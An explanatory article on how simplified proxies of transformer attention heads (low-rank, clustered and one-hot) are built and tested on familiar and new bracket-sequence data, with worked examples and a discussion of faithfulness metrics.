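# Why simplified proxies of neural networks match the original on familiar data and diverge on new data, and what this means for interpretability

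## What is a simplified proxy, and why do researchers study one in place of the model?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. Developers design this procedure, but they do not write the steps the trained network uses to reach an answer, and they almost never know what those steps are, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). Interpretability is the field that tries to work out those steps.

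A simplified proxy is a simpler version of a trained neural network that can still run on inputs, so researchers can compare its results with those of the network they want to explain, the original model. They study a proxy because the original is hard to understand, even though anyone with the weights can follow every multiplication. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) observe in *Causal Abstraction* that this complete low-level account is opaque to human readers. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) made a research question of whether a proxy that matches the original well on familiar inputs also does so on unfamiliar ones, and found that in small models it often does not.

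### How a transformer language model works

Interpretability researchers mostly study transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are the units of a fixed vocabulary. They are usually words or parts of words, though in small experiments a token may be a single character or bracket.

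The model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of *d* numbers called its embedding. In the classic design, it adds to this a second vector that encodes the token's position. From then on, each position in the text has one vector, which a stack of layers updates.

Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. The MLP multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by another matrix. Both parts add their output to the vector already there, so the vector that leaves the last layer equals the embedding plus everything the layers added. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Because it is a sum, they can examine what each component added to it.

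Attention takes place in units called heads, one or more to a layer. A head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices and so obtains a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ together determine how much position $i$ draws on position $j$. The value is what position $j$ supplies. In symbols:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h}\right)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_h}\right)}, \qquad \text{output}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

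Here $d_h$ is the number of entries in a query or key, and the matrix $W_O$ brings the result back to length *d*. The sums stop at position $i$ because the model has to predict each token from the tokens before it. For a given $i$, the weights $A_{ij}$ are positive, sum to one, and make up the attention pattern at that position.

A small case shows the arithmetic. Suppose $d_h$ is 4, and the query at the third position has dot products of 6, 2 and 0 with the three available keys. Dividing by $\sqrt{4}$ gives 3, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, and dividing each by their total gives weights of 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. Most of what the head adds at the third position therefore comes from the first. (Friedman and colleagues leave the division by $\sqrt{d_h}$ out of their formula. Training can absorb a constant factor into the query matrix, so the two versions can compute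 the same things.)

After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the final vector with a learned output vector for each token in the vocabulary. It exponentiates these scores and divides each result by the sum of the results to get probabilities, then predicts the most probable token. Standard transformers also rescale their vectors between steps, which the formulas above omit.

### Finding the parts and saying what they do

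Researchers can study such a model from outside, through pairs of inputs and outputs, or from inside, through its weights and its activations (the numbers it computes on a particular input). The second approach is called mechanistic interpretability. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two approaches this way in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Sharkey and colleagues add a demanding standard of success. By their definition, we understand how a network decides when we can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach some other practical goal.

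Friedman and colleagues divide the work of interpreting a transformer into two stages, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) does the same. Researchers first look for the circuit, the subset of the model's components that carries out a particular behaviour. They often use ablation, which means removing or overwriting a component to see what changes. They then try to explain what each component in the circuit computes.

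The best-known example concerns repetition. Given the sequence A B C A B, a model that has picked up the pattern should predict C. In the first stage, researchers traced this behaviour in a small transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs to two kinds of head, and ablation confirmed that the model's ability to use earlier context depended on these heads. In the second stage, they described what the heads do. A "previous-token head" in the first layer copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of C holds a trace of the B before it. An "induction head" in the second layer, working at the final B, finds the position with that trace and raises the probability of the token there, which is C.

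An explanation of this kind describes both the algorithm and its location in the network, as *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) requires of a satisfactory mechanistic explanation. Sharkey and colleagues also insist on a separate validation step, in which researchers test whether their descriptions are right. According to Friedman and colleagues, methods for finding circuits have had more attention than methods for explaining their components. Researchers simplify when they explain the components. To explain why a head attends where it does, a researcher has to identify which features of the text its queries and keys encode.

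### From a plot to a proxy

Suppose the queries and keys of an attention head have 32 entries each, too many dimensions to picture. To visualise them, a researcher runs the model on a sample of texts, collects the vectors, and applies principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the vectors vary most. The researcher then plots each vector as a dot along the top two directions and colours the dots by some property of the text, such as the number of brackets still open at that point. If the colours form neat bands, the researcher would naturally conclude that the head matches positions by their number of open brackets.

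That conclusion describes a head whose queries and keys have two entries. In the real head they have thirty more, and the explanation fits it only if those thirty make no important difference to the attention pattern. Sorting the vectors into clusters and naming the clusters similarly assumes that all members of a cluster are interchangeable, although in the real head two of them can have different dot products with the same query. Friedman and colleagues describe researchers who interpret a model in these ways as "essentially replacing the original model with a simplified proxy".

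Researchers can also run the model with the simplified version in place. They delete the thirty directions that the plot left out, let the head compute its attention pattern from the remaining two, and run the rest of the model as usual. They can then count how often the resulting predictions agree with the original's. Friedman and colleagues built three kinds of proxy on this principle: one keeps a few directions of the queries and keys, one replaces each query and key with the centre of its cluster, and one forces all of a head's attention onto a single token. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, similarly want explanations in general to be detailed enough to be "runnable", like pseudocode that a programmer could turn into a working program. A runnable explanation commits its author to a definite answer on every input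 it accepts, including inputs the author never considered.

Principal components are no longer the leading tool for analysing language models. They cannot yield more directions than a vector has entries, and many researchers suspect that models represent far more features than that. The methods that replaced them still rely on proxies. For example, a sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds an activation from a few entries in a long learned list of directions. Researchers then study those entries instead of the activation. Barez and colleagues list "the proxy fidelity problem" among the field's open problems. The problem is how to tell whether a proxy has the same mechanisms as the original or only reproduces its behaviour.

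How far to simplify depends on what the explanation is for. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, treat this as an optimisation problem in which the goal is to find the least complex explanation whose error stays below a threshold set by the user. If the threshold is zero, the explanation may be as hard to read as the original model, and if it is very loose, the explanation is easy to read but gives little information about the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that a rough explanation may be enough for monitoring or steering a model, while guarantees about a safety-critical system require a much more precise one. In either case, researchers have to measure the error on some set of inputs, and a proxy can stay below the threshold on one set but far exceed it on another.

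### Familiar data and new data

A child who has practised adding two-digit numbers can be tested on two kinds of new sums. New two-digit sums are in-distribution, which means that they come from the same kind of data as the practice sums. Five-digit sums are out-of-distribution, which means that they differ from the practice sums in a way one can state, here the number of digits. A child who has learned to add column by column and carry can do the five-digit sums too, because the same rule works for longer numbers. Handling new combinations or sizes of familiar parts by applying the same rule is called systematic generalization.

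Suppose we want a simple stand-in for this child. We could use a table of the child's answers to all 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers. The table matches the child on all the practised material, but it has no answer to a five-digit sum that the child would get right, so we would underestimate the child's ability if we relied on it for longer sums. We could instead use a pocket calculator. If the child is careful, the calculator also matches on every two-digit sum, but we would overestimate the child's ability on ten-digit sums, where the calculator stays correct and the child starts to lose track of the carrying.

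With language models, the shift might be from shallow to deeper nesting of brackets, or from one programming language to another. Friedman and colleagues consider only shifts across which the original model can be expected to generalize at least somewhat. This restriction is sensible because if the original model's answers were close to random on the new data, we would learn little about a proxy from its failure to match them.

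### Same output, different steps

A proxy can agree with a model only in its outputs, or also in the steps that produce them. Two methods of sorting a list show the difference. Bubble sort goes along the list, swapping any neighbours that are in the wrong order, and repeats until there is nothing left to swap. Starting from 3, 4, 1, 2, its first pass gives 3, 1, 2, 4 and its second gives 1, 2, 3, 4. Selection sort swaps the smallest number with the one at the front, then does the same with the rest of the list. Starting from the same list, its first pass gives 1, 4, 3, 2 and its second also gives 1, 2, 3, 4.

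Someone who sees only the finished lists cannot tell the two programs apart. The programs are behaviourally faithful to each other because their outputs match, but they are not mechanistically faithful because they reach those outputs by different steps, and their lists already differ after the first pass. Geiger and colleagues use bubble sort to show how a description can gradually lose this information. They first drop the individual comparisons and keep only the list after each pass, then merge the passes, leaving only a map from unsorted lists to sorted ones that describes selection sort equally well.

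The steps matter even to someone who cares only about outputs. If each program is limited to two passes, as a transformer is limited to a fixed number of layers, both still sort 3, 4, 1, 2 correctly. But given 4, 1, 2, 3, bubble sort finishes in one pass, while selection sort stops after two passes at 1, 2, 4, 3. Someone who tested only the first list would report perfect agreement.

Trained networks can also reach the same answers by different algorithms, so a correct answer does not show which algorithm produced it. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) examines networks trained on modular arithmetic, in which nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock. Earlier work had found one algorithm, the "Clock", in a network trained on such a task. The new experiments found others, including the "Pizza" and some more complicated procedures, and some networks ran several copies of an algorithm in parallel.

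Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic faithfulness, which they call explanatory faithfulness, in a way that researchers can measure. An explanation is faithful in this sense to the extent that the intermediate values it gives for each layer closely match the model's activations at that layer, for inputs from some data distribution. If every step matches, the outputs will match too, but the outputs can also match when the steps differ. Gauderis and colleagues stress that faithfulness is relative to a data distribution and may be approximate, so even a proxy whose inner steps match the original's on familiar inputs may diverge from it on others.

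### Why the untested cases matter most

Researchers can usually find out what a model does on a particular input by running it. Explanations are more useful for questions that can't be answered this way. Sharkey and colleagues say that one goal of interpretability is to predict how models will act in unseen situations. Barez and colleagues say that mechanistic methods are most needed for tasks such as verifying that a model lacks some capability, or giving safety guarantees that hold beyond the inputs already evaluated.

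Researchers usually test a proxy only on those inputs. Barez and colleagues describe one major line of circuit research in which the researcher defines a behaviour by a dataset of queries, and a circuit counts as successful if it recovers the model's performance on that dataset. If an auditor finds no mechanism for deception in a proxy that passes such a check, the original model might still contain one, because the two can compute the same outputs differently. The auditor needs to know whether close agreement on familiar data is any reason to trust the proxy about situations that nobody has tried.

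## How are low-rank, clustered and one-hot proxies built?

Friedman and colleagues' three proxies all change the step that determines where an attention head attends. The low-rank and clustered proxies alter the queries and keys, and the one-hot proxy alters the attention pattern computed from them. The values, the MLPs and all the weights stay the same, so any difference in the model's predictions comes from the altered attention.

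The main test case was a small transformer trained on sequences of nested brackets, such as ([]{}). To predict a closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. The second layer's single attention head appears to do this. Each of its query and key vectors has 32 entries.

### Low-rank: keep a few directions

To build the low-rank proxy, the researchers run the original model on 1,000 training sequences and collect the head's queries and keys. They stack all these vectors as the rows of one tall matrix and compute its singular value decomposition (SVD):

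$$\begin{bmatrix} K \\ Q \end{bmatrix} = U \Sigma V^\top$$

The columns of $V$ are directions $v_1, v_2, \ldots$ at right angles to one another, each of length one. The diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ holds one singular value for each direction, in descending order. The square of a singular value is the total squared length of the collected vectors along that direction, so $v_1$ is the direction along which the vectors are longest overall. (Principal component analysis does the same after subtracting the average vector.)

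The researchers keep the first $r$ directions as a matrix $V_r$ and replace every query and key, on any input, by its projection:

$$\tilde q = V_r V_r^\top q, \qquad \tilde k = V_r V_r^\top k$$

Multiplying by $V_r^\top$ gives the vector's $r$ coordinates along the kept directions. Multiplying by $V_r$ turns these back into a vector with 32 entries that has no component in any other direction. The head then computes its attention pattern from $\tilde q$ and $\tilde k$ with the usual formula. We can see what this leaves out by splitting the original score into one term for each direction:

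$$q \cdot k = \sum_{i=1}^{r} (v_i \cdot q)(v_i \cdot k) \;+\; \sum_{i=r+1}^{d_h} (v_i \cdot q)(v_i \cdot k)$$

The proxy keeps the first sum and drops the second.

Each term is a product, so a direction matters to the scores only if both the queries and the keys extend along it. The SVD of the stacked matrix instead ranks directions by the total squared length of the queries and keys along them. Suppose that along one direction every key is 3 or −3 and every query is 0.1, while along another every key and every query is 1 or −1. With equal numbers of queries and keys, the first direction has the larger total, so a proxy with $r = 1$ keeps it, even though it contributes only 0.3 or −0.3 to each score and the discarded direction contributes 1 or −1.

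Lesens, Rakhshan and Rabusseau (2025), in *KQ-SVD*, analysed this mismatch because engineers use similar projections to save memory during text generation. They proved that decomposing the score matrix, $KQ^\top$, gives the most accurate low-rank approximation of the scores, whereas decomposing the stacked vectors generally does not. Multiplying all keys by a constant and dividing all queries by it leaves attention unchanged but alters the stacked decomposition. In the language model Llama2-7B, a constant of 10 made the stacked method almost exactly as inaccurate as one that ignored the queries. The top directions in a plot of queries and keys therefore depend partly on a scale that doesn't affect the network. *AttSVD* (2026), another compression method, avoids this problem by weighting the keys according to the queries.

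Researchers hope to be able to interpret the directions they keep. In the bracket model, Friedman and colleagues found that the first two directions together encode nesting depth (the number of brackets still open) as a vector's angle and position in the sequence as its length. The third direction separates odd depths from even ones. This helps the model because there is always an even number of brackets between a bracket and its partner, so the opening bracket that the head needs is always an even number of positions back. Plots of these directions suggest that the head matches positions by depth and prefers later ones.

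### Clustered: sort the vectors into cases

The clustered proxy starts from the same sample, but here the researchers handle queries and keys separately. They apply k-means, an algorithm that divides vectors into a chosen number of groups. It starts with trial centres, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats these steps until the groups settle. When the proxy runs, every query gives way to the nearest query centre and every key to the nearest key centre:

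$$\tilde q = \arg\min_{c \,\in\, C_Q} \lVert q - c \rVert, \qquad \tilde k = \arg\min_{c \,\in\, C_K} \lVert k - c \rVert$$

where $C_Q$ and $C_K$ are the two sets of centres. All 32 dimensions remain, but the vectors can take only a few values. With 16 clusters of each kind, the head has just 256 possible scores, which would fit in a table of 16 rows and 16 columns.

If we write each vector as its centre plus a remainder, $q = \tilde q + \delta_q$ and $k = \tilde k + \delta_k$, the original score becomes

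$$q \cdot k = \tilde q \cdot \tilde k + \tilde q \cdot \delta_k + \delta_q \cdot \tilde k + \delta_q \cdot \delta_k$$

and the proxy keeps only the first term, which for a given query is the same for every key in a cluster.

Clustering lets researchers describe the head case by case. Using 16 clusters for the bracket model, Friedman and colleagues found that most query clusters corresponded to a particular depth and that the nearest key cluster usually had the same depth. This suggests rules such as "from depth 3, attend to depth 3". The rules were imperfect because some clusters did not seem to separate depths two levels apart. They also left out part of the task, since the head has to attend to the most recent bracket when several earlier ones have the right depth.

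### One-hot: attend to a single position

The one-hot proxy leaves the queries and keys alone. It computes the original scores, finds the highest, and gives that position all the attention:

$$\tilde A_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } j = \arg\max_{m \le i} \; q_i \cdot k_m \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The head's output is then $W_O v_j$, where $j$ is the highest-scoring position. The proxy always attends to the key that scores highest in the original, but its output doesn't depend on how far that score exceeds the others.

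A one-hot proxy loses little when a head already puts nearly all its attention on one position, but it loses important information when the head needs an average. The bracket model's first-layer head attends broadly across the sequence, apparently to work out the depth. In an idealised version of this calculation, opening brackets count as 1 and closing brackets as −1. After four opening and two closing brackets, an even average over the six positions gives 2/6, from which later parts of the model can recover the depth of 2. A one-hot head would give 1 or −1 and lose the count. Friedman and colleagues applied the one-hot simplification to the second layer, where earlier studies of similar models had found that almost all attention went to the most recent unmatched opening bracket.

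For a head like this, researchers hope to read the proxy as a pointer from each position to a single earlier one. They can then check whether the pointers follow a rule, such as always leading to that bracket.

### A worked example

In a small example, a head has queries and keys with only two entries. The query is (2, 0.3), and the three keys are (2, 0.2), (−1, 0.1) and (0.5, −0.1). If we omit the division by $\sqrt{d_h}$, the first key's score is 2 × 2 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 4.06, and the other scores are computed the same way. For the low-rank proxy, we assume that the sample gave the first coordinate as the top direction, and we keep only that coordinate. For the clustered proxy, we assume that the query and the first key are their own centres, and that the other two keys share their average, (−0.25, 0), as a centre.

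| Version of the head | Scores | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.06, −1.97, 0.97 | 0.954, 0.002, 0.043 |
| Low-rank | 4.00, −2.00, 1.00 | 0.950, 0.002, 0.047 |
| Clustered | 4.06, −0.50, −0.50 | 0.980, 0.010, 0.010 |
| One-hot | 4.06, −1.97, 0.97 | 1, 0, 0 |

All four versions give the first key far more attention than any other. If the rest of the network depends only on the value at that position, they will very probably produce the same prediction, and someone who compares predictions will conclude that all three proxies are faithful.

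The proxies differ more in how they treat the small weights. The low-rank proxy barely changes them, because the second coordinate contributes no more than 0.06 to any score. The clustered proxy gives the second and third keys equal weight, although the original head gives the third almost 19 times as much weight as the second. The one-hot proxy sets both weights to zero. These differences would matter if a later layer relied on the third key's small contribution.

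### Which proxies depend on the data

The directions and the cluster centres both come from the sample of 1,000 sequences, so a different sample would give the same network a different low-rank proxy and a different clustered one. If the sample in the example had not contained the key (−1, 0.1), the second centre would be (0.5, −0.1). This would still be the nearest centre to (−1, 0.1) when that key appeared later, so the clustered proxy would give the key a weight of about 0.042, compared with 0.010 when the sample includes it and 0.002 in the original network. Friedman and colleagues call such simplifications data-dependent.

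The one-hot proxy is called data-agnostic because it applies the same rule to every input and has no parameters to fit. But researchers thought of it after seeing how such models attend on bracket sequences, so even a data-independent simplification can suit one kind of input better than another.

Low-rank methods can also work without a sample. An attention score depends on the vectors at two positions and on the product of the head's query and key matrices, so researchers can decompose that product directly. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) does this for GPT-2, an early language model, and reports that some of the resulting directions correlate with features of words that matter to the task. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) instead decomposes the product of the value and output matrices, for heads in CLIP, a model that links images with text. These decompositions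 rank directions by how strongly the weights amplify them, which may differ from how much the model uses them on real inputs.

### Where the methods came from

The clustered proxy comes from work on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and update a state vector after each. In the 1990s, researchers tried to turn these networks into finite automata. A finite automaton has a fixed set of states and a rule for moving between them on each symbol, and it accepts or rejects a sequence based on the state it ends in.

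In *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, Omlin and Giles (1996) divided each neuron's range into a few equal intervals, which split the space of state vectors into boxes. They started from the box containing the network's initial state, fed in each possible symbol, and noted which box the network reached. Each new box became a state of the automaton, and they repeated the process until no new boxes appeared. Finally, they merged states wherever doing so did not change the automaton's output.

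The outcome depended on the number of intervals. Different automata often classified every training string correctly but disagreed on longer strings. For networks trained on 1,000 strings, the smallest such automaton misclassified on average 0.02% of random strings with 1,000 symbols, the other automata 4.41%, and the networks 4.59%. Omlin and Giles wanted to recover the rule behind the training data, so an automaton more accurate than its network served their purpose, but it would wrongly predict the network's output on some strings.

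Networks with many neurons produce too many boxes to manage, and k-means clustering is an alternative. But it can group vectors that move to different clusters on the same symbol. Researchers commonly keep only the most frequent transition, according to *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020). Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, objected that both methods fix the partition in advance and cannot detect when it is too coarse. They started with a single cluster and split it only when a specific input showed that it combined states the network treats differently. On two networks trained on balanced brackets, their automata were correct to a nesting depth of eight, while k-means with up to 100 clusters produced automata that followed the rule only roughly and only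 to depth three.

Transformers process the positions of a text in parallel, so they have no single state that they update with each symbol. Friedman and colleagues instead cluster the queries and keys of one attention head and run the rest of the model normally. Their method fixes the clusters beforehand, as the older k-means methods do.

The closest precedent for the low-rank proxy is *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), which studied attention heads in Chinchilla, a much larger language model with 70 billion parameters. At the end of a multiple-choice question, these heads attend to the letter of the correct answer. The researchers collected the keys at the answer letters and the queries at the final token from 1,024 prompts, subtracted the averages, and kept three directions. These captured only about 65% to 80% of the variance, but attention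 computed from them worked as well as the full version. The researchers guessed that the directions meant "Nth item in a list" and tested this by changing the labels. When they replaced A, B, C and D with random capitals, the three directions recovered only a third to a half of the heads' effect, so this interpretation was only partly right.

More recent work looks for directions that match a feature chosen in advance, so it can find only features that researchers already know to look for. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, compare keys that match a query on the chosen feature with keys that do not, and decompose the difference between the two sets of query-key products. In Llama 3.1-8B, some heads pick out the items in a list that belong to a requested category, such as fruits or animals. One direction was enough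 for each of five categories. When the researchers swapped two words' coordinates along these five directions, much of the attention moved from one word to the other, but some stayed, which suggests that the heads also use features the method had not captured.

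## How is a proxy tested on structures it has not seen?

To test a proxy on new inputs, researchers need to know exactly what is new about them. This is difficult with ordinary text, because two sentences can differ in vocabulary, length, topic and grammar at once. Friedman and colleagues' main test case uses nested brackets, which are much easier to control.

### The bracket languages

A string of brackets is balanced if every closing bracket matches the most recent opening bracket that is still open. For example, `([]{})` is balanced, but `([)]` is not, because the round bracket closes while the square one is still open. Dyck-*k* is the set of all balanced strings with *k* types of bracket. *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) introduced Dyck-(*k*, *m*), which allows at most *m* brackets to be open at once. The limit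 is meant to make the language resemble human language, in which phrases sit inside other phrases but rarely more than three deep.

In symbols, the nesting depth at position $t$ is

$$d(w_{1:t}) = \text{number of opening brackets in } w_{1:t} \;-\; \text{number of closing brackets in } w_{1:t}$$

The depth after each bracket in `([{}])` is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0, so the string belongs to Dyck-(3, 3) but not to Dyck-(3, 2). Friedman and colleagues trained their models on Dyck-(20, 10), which has 20 types of bracket and a maximum depth of 10. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) also trained their basic models on this language in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*.

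The bracket structure of a string is what remains when we ignore the types and write only O for opening and C for closing. The strings `()[]` and `{}()` both have the structure OCOC. Three pairs of brackets can form five structures: OOOCCC, OOCOCC, OOCCOC, OCOOCC and OCOCOC. The number for *n* pairs is the *n*th Catalan number,

$$C_n = \frac{1}{n+1}\binom{2n}{n},$$

which reaches 2,674,440 for 14 pairs. (The depth limit rules out a few of these.) With 20 types, each structure of *n* pairs also stands for $20^n$ different strings.

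### The training strings and the four test sets

Hewitt and colleagues generate strings one token at a time. When no bracket is open, the generator either opens one or ends the string, with equal probability. At intermediate depths it opens or closes a bracket with equal probability, and at the maximum depth it must close one. It picks the type of each opening bracket at random. Friedman and colleagues drew 200,000 training strings this way and discarded any longer than 512 tokens, counting the start and end tokens.

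*Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) is the source of the idea of testing on new structures. It examines whether transformers learn the nesting rule or some other rule that happens to fit the training strings. Each of the four test sets contains 20,000 strings. The examples below come from a toy version whose training set contains only `()[]` and `([]{})`.

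| Test set | Contents | Toy example |
|---|---|---|
| Seen structures | New strings whose structure occurs in the training set | `{}()` |
| Unseen structures, length up to 32 | Strings whose structure does not occur in the training set | `()[]{}` |
| Unseen structures, length over 32 | The same, but longer | |
| Greater depth | Strings from Dyck-(20, 20) that nest more deeply than the training strings | `{[()]}` |

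The paper defines the last set inconsistently. The main text gives its maximum depth as "at least 10", which would include strings no deeper than the deepest training strings, but in the table of examples the strings must be deeper than any in training.

Friedman and colleagues divided the unseen structures by length because their sampling procedure had produced a seen-structure set with much shorter strings than the training set. If a proxy did worse on one mixed set of unseen structures, we could not tell whether the new structures or the extra length were responsible. Length alone can cause errors. In *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) trained recurrent networks on Dyck languages with two types of bracket until they closed every bracket correctly on new strings of the training length. They then tested the networks on strings about ten times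 as long, with the same depth limit. Networks trained in the usual way, with a token that marks the end of each string, scored 0.60 to 0.68 out of 1, while those trained without the token scored 0.86 to 0.98.

The division allows two comparisons. Comparing seen structures with short unseen ones mostly isolates the effect of novelty, and comparing short unseen structures with long ones mostly isolates the effect of length. Neither comparison is exact. The unseen structures in the short set probably tend to be near the set's maximum length, since the shortest structures are the most likely to occur in training.

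Strings in the depth set also tend to be long. A string needs at least 22 brackets to reach depth 11 and return to zero, and it usually has many more because random opening and closing brackets mostly cancel out. Hewitt and colleagues calculate that the expected time to reach the maximum depth grows with the square of that depth. The long unseen structures are therefore a better baseline for the effect of depth than the seen ones.

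The more recent *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization* (2026) separates length from other changes more fully. It trained models on Dyck-(30, 5) strings of at most 40 tokens, then tested them on strings of up to 2,560 tokens from the same generator and, in a separate test, on strings with a different distribution.

### Comparing attention patterns

The proxies all alter attention, so the first thing to compare is the attention pattern. Friedman and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two patterns $P$ and $Q$ over the same positions, let $M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$ be their average. Then

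$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j P_j \ln\frac{P_j}{M_j} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_j Q_j \ln\frac{Q_j}{M_j}$$

where a term with $P_j = 0$ or $Q_j = 0$ counts as zero. The result is 0 if the patterns are identical and $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ if they have no position in common. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

In the worked example of the previous section, the original head's weights were (0.954, 0.002, 0.043) and the one-hot proxy's were (1, 0, 0). Their average is (0.977, 0.001, 0.0215). The first sum is

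$$0.954 \ln\frac{0.954}{0.977} + 0.002 \ln 2 + 0.043 \ln 2 \approx 0.0085$$

and the second is $\ln(1/0.977) \approx 0.0233$. Half their total is about 0.016 nats, or just over 2% of the maximum. The same calculation gives about 0.007 for the clustered proxy and 0.00005 for the low-rank one.

A simpler measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, compares $P$ with $Q$ directly instead of comparing each with the average. It would be infinite here because the one-hot proxy gives zero weight to positions that have nonzero weight in the original.

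A small divergence does not guarantee the same output. Suppose a head gives two positions weights of 0.51 and 0.49, and its proxy gives them 0.49 and 0.51. The divergence is only 0.0002, but the position with the most attention has changed, and the prediction may change too. If the proxy instead puts all its weight on the first position, the divergence is about 0.21, but the prediction will hardly change if both positions supply the same value.

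### Comparing predictions

Friedman and colleagues therefore also measure what they call Same Prediction, the proportion of cases in which the original model and the proxy rank the same token first:

$$\text{Same Prediction} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\,\hat y_{\text{original}}(x_i) = \hat y_{\text{proxy}}(x_i)\,\right]$$

The bracketed expression counts as 1 if the two predictions are equal and 0 otherwise. If a proxy scores 99% on familiar data and 90% on new data, its faithfulness gap is nine percentage points. (Friedman and colleagues call this a "generalization gap".)

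This measure ignores confidence. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) describes two models that are both 90% accurate on a two-way choice. One typically gives its options probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and the other 0.65 and 0.35. A score based only on which answers are right can show perfect agreement between them. Similarly, a proxy could always match the original's top choice and still be useless for predicting where the original is close to changing its answer.

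Murty and colleagues measure accuracy, the share of correct predictions, only on closing brackets. The type of a closing bracket is determined by the brackets before it, while the type of an opening bracket can't be predicted because the generator picks it at random. The model's prediction is whichever of the 20 closing brackets it ranks highest, so a random guess would be right 5% of the time.

They also leave out brackets fewer than 10 positions from their partner, as do Friedman and colleagues. Below the maximum depth, half of all opening brackets close immediately, so an average over all pairs would cover mostly trivial cases. A bracket and its partner always have an even number of brackets between them, so the closest partners included are 11 positions apart, with five complete pairs in between.

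Hewitt and colleagues had used a stricter score. They computed accuracy separately for each distance and averaged the results, so rare long distances counted as much as common short ones. They gave credit only if the correct bracket received more than 80% of the probability assigned to all closing brackets.

### Why accuracy is not faithfulness

It is tempting to compare a proxy with its original by comparing their accuracy. But suppose that each of them gets 75 out of 100 inputs right. If they make the same 25 mistakes, they agree on all 100 inputs. If their mistakes fall on different inputs, they agree on only 50. They could also fail on the same 25 inputs but choose different wrong brackets, and then they would agree on 75. In general, if the accuracies $a$ and $b$ add up to at least 1,

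$$a + b - 1 \;\le\; \text{agreement} \;\le\; 1 - |a - b|$$

When the original model is perfect, both limits on agreement equal the proxy's accuracy, so agreement and accuracy are the same. The original bracket models are nearly perfect on both seen and unseen structures. On the depth set they are only about 75% accurate, so a proxy with the same accuracy may agree with them on as few as half the inputs or as many as all of them. A proxy that made no mistakes would agree with them on only about 75% of inputs.

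The same confusion arises in knowledge distillation, where engineers train a small "student" network to imitate a larger "teacher". In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers to imitate a teacher of identical design. Using more images for the imitation made the students agree with the teacher more often but also made them less accurate. The students had been more accurate than the teacher, which was possible only because they had failed to copy it. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only weak correlations between a student's performance and its agreement with its teacher. Conversely, *Faithful to What?* (2025) describes linear stand-ins that closely matched a network's outputs but predicted the data worse than the network, and in some cases worse than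 a linear model trained directly on the data.

High agreement can also be a by-product of high accuracy. Stanton and colleagues note that a model that is 95% accurate must agree with any 75% accurate model on at least 70% of inputs, and with any 55% accurate model on at most 60%, even if all three were trained independently. One remedy is to calculate how much agreement to expect from accuracy alone. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which compares vision models with people, does this for agreement on whether each answer is right or wrong. Two independent observers who are each 75% accurate are both right or both wrong on 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5% of items, so only agreement above 62.5% indicates that they find the same items difficult.

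Stanton and colleagues instead train a second student on a different teacher, as a control, and check how well it agrees with the first teacher. If it agrees just as well as the first student does, the agreement comes from shared skill at the task. Researchers could run a similar check on a proxy by comparing it with a second network trained like the original but from a different random start. If the proxy matched both networks equally well, we would learn about the task, or about models of this kind, but nothing specific to the original.

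### Scoring only the correct cases

In their main results on computer code, Friedman and colleagues count agreement only where the original model's prediction is correct. One argument for this is that a model's wrong predictions often have low confidence, so even a slight simplification may change one wrong answer to another, which adds noise to the comparison.

On inputs the original gets right, agreeing with the original is the same as being correct, so a score limited to those inputs measures the proxy's accuracy on questions the original can answer. Suppose the original gets 75 of 100 inputs right. One proxy is always correct, so it anticipates none of the original's mistakes. Another reproduces 90% of the original's correct answers and 90% of its mistakes. An auditor who wants to know how the original will fail needs the second proxy, but the filtered score ranks the first higher, at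 100% to 90%. Scoring agreement on all 100 inputs ranks the second higher, at 90% to 75%.

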